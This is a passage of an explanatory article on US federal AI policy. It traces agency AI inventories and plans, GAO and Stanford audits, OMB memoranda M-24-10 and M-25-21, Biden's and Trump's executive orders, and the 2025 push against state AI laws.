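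The new inventory is easier to use than the early ones because OMB now puts the entries in a single public file, but its quality is still uneven. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed uses labeled high-impact, meaning they significantly affect people, lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Some agencies also leave out the identification numbers that would let outsiders follow a system from year to year. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards than the year before. The inventory also doesn't cover AI that Trump's Department of Government Efficiency deployed.

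### The memo's AI plans

Agencies did no better with the AI plans that the memo required by May 2021. In November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from only five of 41 agencies: the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the EPA, and the U.S. Agency for International Development.

The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan. Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that might let it regulate AI, 32 active collections of AI-related information, ten barriers to the use of AI and four planned regulatory actions. The researchers could not find a plan from the Transportation Department, which oversees aviation and car safety.

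The figure of 41 was an estimate. The duty applied to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers, and a White House committee was supposed to decide which agencies those were. It published no list, and a committee member did not answer when the researchers asked. GAO later learned that the White House science office had designated 14 of the 23 agencies GAO audited but had not told them. Some were still unsure of their status in 2023. The office rejected GAO's recommendation to send out a list.

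GAO's count was therefore much smaller. Six designated agencies said they had regulatory powers over AI, but only Health and Human Services and Justice had written plans. Interior cited a lack of resources. Agriculture said its AI work was mostly internal research, although the plans were supposed to cover how agencies regulate other people's AI. Transportation sent its plan to OMB in April 2024, nearly three years late.

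Four of the five agencies in the Stanford count told GAO they had no regulatory powers over AI, which makes the Energy Department's "None" look less negligent. But some agencies may have read their powers too narrowly. Commerce also said it had no such powers, although in 2020 it was restricting exports of AI software for analyzing satellite images.

### Why agencies fell short

The best-supported explanation is that the instructions were vague. Officials did not know which agencies owed AI plans, whether the parts of a department should report separately, or where research ended and use began. Both the Stanford study and the GAO audit found errors that follow from these uncertainties. But vagueness does not explain everything. Customs and Border Protection knew that it was using facial recognition, and the order clearly required OMB to post a roadmap.

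Lawrence and colleagues put more weight on a shortage of expertise and committed leadership. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. A shortage of expertise would help explain why agencies struggled to identify and assess their AI, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out a contact person.

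The change of administration probably contributed to the first delays. The council's instructions were due 12 days after Biden took office, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest agencies may take an order less seriously when a departing president signs it. But OMB had already issued the memo 15 months late under Trump, and the gaps GAO found in 2023 came more than two years after the handover.

The order also set no penalty for ignoring it, so compliance depended largely on oversight. Nearly all the agencies known to have posted something after the Stanford findings came out were large ones whose finances OMB oversees closely. The researchers take this as a sign that White House pressure works. But Congress made inventories a legal requirement that same month, so it is hard to tell whether the pressure or the new law prompted the agencies to act.

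## What did Biden keep and change, and what remains in force?

Biden revoked neither the 2020 memo nor the trustworthy AI order. His administration built on the order for the government's own AI, making some of its vaguer duties specific, but took a different course from the memo on private AI. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025 but kept much of Biden's system for government AI. In April 2025, OMB referred regulators back to the 2020 memo.

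### Congress makes inventories a legal duty

In December 2022 Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act as part of a defense bill, making the AI use case inventory a statutory requirement that a president cannot end by revoking an order. According to GAO, the Act had OMB require agencies to prepare inventories by February 23, 2023, update them, share them with one another and publish what they lawfully could. The Act also required OMB to consider the trustworthy AI order's principles when writing guidance on government AI.

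The Act covers more agencies than the order because its definition of an agency includes independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Department of Defense is still exempt from the inventory duty. That duty lasts only five years and will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress renews it, whereas the order has no end date.

The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, also limits what a president can undo. It requires OMB to issue a memorandum on how agencies acquire and use AI, and to update it every two years. Agencies must then publish plans for following it. A new administration can rewrite the memorandum but cannot lawfully withdraw it without replacing it.

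### Biden's safeguards for government AI

Shalanda Young, Biden's OMB director, issued the first such memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave every agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. It also gave these officers the responsibilities that section 8 of the trustworthy AI order had created within each agency.

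The main addition was a set of minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Rights-impacting AI serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's civil rights or access to government services. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect things like human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Before using either kind, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups, tell people when it contributed to a decision against them, and let them opt out where practicable.

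Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to follow these practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant a one-year extension. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work.

OMB described all this as an elaboration of the 2020 principles. Replying to public comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB rejected calls to ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. It noted that the trustworthy AI order already required AI to be accurate, reliable and lawful, and argued that the new practices would make agencies manage the risks.

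One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI. OMB cited the two statutes and its long-standing authority over government information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but it declined to commit to that. The safeguards were binding in that OMB could demand compliance, but M-24-10, like the 2020 order, created no rights for the public.

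### From regular testing to a yearly review

The rules became firmer and Trump's second administration then loosened them, as the principle of regular monitoring shows. Russell Vought, who had returned as OMB director, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), merged Biden's two categories into one, "high-impact AI".

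| | Trustworthy AI order (2020) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI subject to the principles | AI affecting rights or safety | High-impact AI |
| Timing of human review | Regular testing, with no set interval | At least yearly, and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Independent reviewer | No requirement | Someone with no direct role in developing or operating the AI | Required for the impact assessment, but not expressly for later monitoring |
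| When the agency must stop | No set point | When risks are unacceptable and it cannot reduce them enough | When it cannot properly reduce the risks |

After the public comments, OMB's M-24-10 separated continuous monitoring, mainly meant to detect changes in how well the AI worked, from a broader human review of whether the risks, benefits and needs had changed. M-25-21 combines the two in one paragraph and no longer requires the human review at least once a year.

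Both memoranda presume that AI for diagnosing patients, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs' X-ray software, needs the safeguards. If a hospital's new scanners made the software miss tumors, M-24-10 would probably have treated the change as significant, which required a human review and a new test in real conditions. Under M-25-21, the hospital's monitoring must be designed to detect such a change, and its impact assessment must set out when the software needs reassessing. Neither memorandum specifies how many missed tumors are too many. The yearly review gave auditors something to check, but the agency still decided what performance was acceptable.

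### Better compliance, at least on paper

Agencies responded much faster to M-24-10 than to the Trump-era documents. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had published a plan for following M-24-10 or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 12% of covered agencies had published the AI plans due under Trump's AI leadership order.

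These figures measure different things. The 12% comes from the earlier Stanford count of agency plans for regulating AI outside the federal government. The 86% is 30 of 35 large agencies, which had to explain how they would govern their own AI. Of all 266 agencies the researchers looked at, only 55 (21%) had published a plan or statement.

Still, the largest agencies improved. All 24 published a plan within several weeks of the deadline, 19 of them on time. Of the 42 agencies with full plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI. The plans were weaker on details. Only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how the agencies were applying them.

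Stanford HAI found that 89% of the publicly named new chief AI officers already held another post, such as chief information officer, and that 65% of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budget documents. The study's data end on October 20, 2024, six weeks before the safeguards were due, so it covers agencies' preparations but not whether they tested or monitored their AI as required.

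### Biden's different course on private AI

On his first day in office, January 20, 2021, Biden issued Executive Order 13992, which revoked six of Trump's orders on regulation. The best known had required agencies to identify two existing rules to repeal for every new one. Biden did not revoke the AI leadership order, under which OMB had written the memo, so the memo stayed in effect. But agencies that wanted to write AI rules no longer had to identify old ones to repeal.

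Biden's OMB seems to have made little use of the 2020 regulation memo. M-24-10 excluded rules for AI outside government and did not refer agencies to the 2020 memo for advice on them. Young's 2023 draft of M-24-10 also excluded them. The missing reference is weak evidence that OMB had abandoned the 2020 memo, since M-24-10 was about a different subject. In 2023, GAO still treated the agency AI plans as required.

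Supporters of regulation also found a use for those plans. The memo had called for agencies to identify what they could already do about AI, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted that information. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it regretted that only the Department of Health and Human Services appeared to have described its powers in detail.

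In October 2022, the White House science office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which listed five things people should be able to expect from automated systems: safety and effectiveness, protection from discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The memo also covers safety, discrimination, privacy and disclosure, but as matters for a regulator to weigh when deciding whether a rule is worth its cost. The *Blueprint* had no legal force, so it didn't override the memo or give anyone a new right.

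Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, went further by requiring companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training plans, protections against model theft, and safety test results. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For legal authority, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order also encouraged independent regulators to consider using all their powers to protect consumers from AI-related fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy.

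Biden's reporting duty clearly departed from the memo, which put no duties on companies and focused on narrow AI. The duty applied to general-purpose models because of what they might become able to do, before anyone had shown that a particular product caused harm. However, companies had to report to the government and did not need its permission to release a model. The memo allows disclosure requirements, one of the lighter kinds of regulation, where existing law is not enough.

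### What Trump revoked and what OMB kept

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duties it had created. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he called for a new AI action plan and told OMB to revise M-24-10. M-24-10 stayed in force after the revocation until OMB replaced it in April.

M-25-21 keeps the chief AI officers, the governance boards at large agencies, the inventories and most of the minimum practices. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, train its operators and offer human review of decisions where appropriate. Vought repeatedly cites the trustworthy AI order and tells agencies to align their internal policies with it.

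The changes mostly favor faster adoption:

- Agencies no longer have a general duty to notify people of AI-assisted decisions against them or to let them opt out.
- They need not test rights-impacting AI for differences in performance across demographic groups, although they must plan for and watch for unlawful discrimination.
- An option to submit feedback, where appropriate, replaces the duty to consult affected communities.
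- Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them, but agencies must apply the practices where practicable.
- A lower-ranking official can decide that a use on OMB's list is not really high-impact, provided the official notifies the chief AI officer in writing.

OMB also shortened the list of uses that it presumes need safeguards. It removed election systems, copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, detecting emotions, and recommendations on child custody. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to any of these uses that meet the general definition of high-impact AI.

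Four months after Biden's deadline for AI safeguards, Vought's replacement gave agencies another 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put safeguards in place. In the meantime, an agency that had missed Biden's deadline no longer had to stop using AI that lacked them.

Agencies had to post their 2025 inventories more than two months before the new deadline, so the gaps that Brookings found in them do not show whether agencies met that deadline. An agency that left an entry incomplete may still have run the test, but outsiders will find it harder to tell.

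### Continuity or a fundamental shift?

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that M-25-21 and a companion memorandum on buying AI were more striking for their continuity with earlier policy than for their changes, although the White House presented its 2025 policy as a fundamental shift from Biden's approach. The article traced the new guidance back through Biden's safeguards to the trustworthy AI order.

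Brookings has the better case on the management of government AI. An official who ran an agency's AI program in 2024 would have most of the same duties in 2026. But Brookings gives less attention to the protections that mattered most to individuals. If an agency uses AI in refusing someone a benefit, that person might still get a human review, but OMB no longer requires the agency to tell them about the AI's part in the decision. Brookings also credits the new memorandum with adding public disclosure of waivers, but Young had already required agencies to publish a summary of each one.

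Federal law required some of the continuity. The AI in Government Act required OMB to have some guidance, including on best practices for addressing discriminatory effects, and the Advancing American AI Act required inventories. Neither statute lists the minimum practices, though, so Vought could have removed many more of them. OMB's decision to keep those that remained suggests that officials found at least some of them useful, or compatible with using AI more widely.

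The White House's description is more accurate for private AI. Trump ended the reporting requirements for powerful models. In a footnote to M-25-21, Vought also told agencies that they "should consult" the 2020 memo for guidance on regulating AI outside government, a reference that M-24-10 lacked. The shift was therefore partly a return to Trump's first-term policy.

### A stronger push against state laws

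The 2020 memo only allowed agencies to act against some state laws. Trump went well beyond that on December 11, 2025, when he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that treats state AI laws as a problem for the whole government to act on.

The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify especially burdensome state laws and restrict some federal broadband money for states that have them. It also called on communications and consumer-protection regulators to consider federal standards or policies that could override state law. It called for a bill to create a single national framework that would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

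| | The memo (2020) | The state-law order (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each agency, within its own field | The Justice and Commerce departments, other agencies and White House advisers |
| Main methods | Federal rules and other existing powers | Lawsuits, funding conditions, federal standards and a proposed statute |
| Reason for restraint | A national standard may not be essential | Certain subjects are exempt from the proposed statute |

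Like the memo, the 2025 order cancels no state law by itself. The Justice Department must persuade a court to strike one down. Congress had shown little support for a broad ban on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill.

The memo generally discourages the federal rules that would displace state ones. The order's lawsuits and funding conditions also avoid this tension, because neither requires an agency to regulate AI first.

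### Legal status

The trustworthy AI order and the 2020 memo were both still in force in July 2025. GAO's list of AI requirements current as of that month drew on five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. These sources included both documents and the AI leadership order, but not Executive Order 14110 or M-24-10.

Some parts of the documents on GAO's list no longer matter. The AI leadership order still includes a duty to advise a council on the American workforce that, according to the White House science office, no longer exists. The memo's only firm deadline, for agency AI plans, passed in 2021, leaving mainly its advice on when and how to regulate.

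That advice may matter more now than it did in 2020. In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended OIRA's review to significant rules from independent regulators, but exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. OIRA can now raise the memo when it reviews a Securities and Exchange Commission draft rule on AI in finance, as it already could with draft rules from the Food and Drug Administration.

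The trustworthy AI order has more support from other rules. M-25-21 requires agencies to follow it, and the statute also requires inventories until 2028. Trump built on the order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, which directs agencies to buy large language models (the systems behind chatbots) only if they meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". If a president revoked the 2020 order, agencies would still have to list their AI while the statute or M-25-21 applied, but the nine principles would lose their own legal force.

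OMB must next update its guidance on government AI by April 3, 2027. It could then restore the yearly review, weaken the safeguards further or leave them unchanged. The 2020 memo has no such deadline, so it stays in force until OMB withdraws or replaces it.
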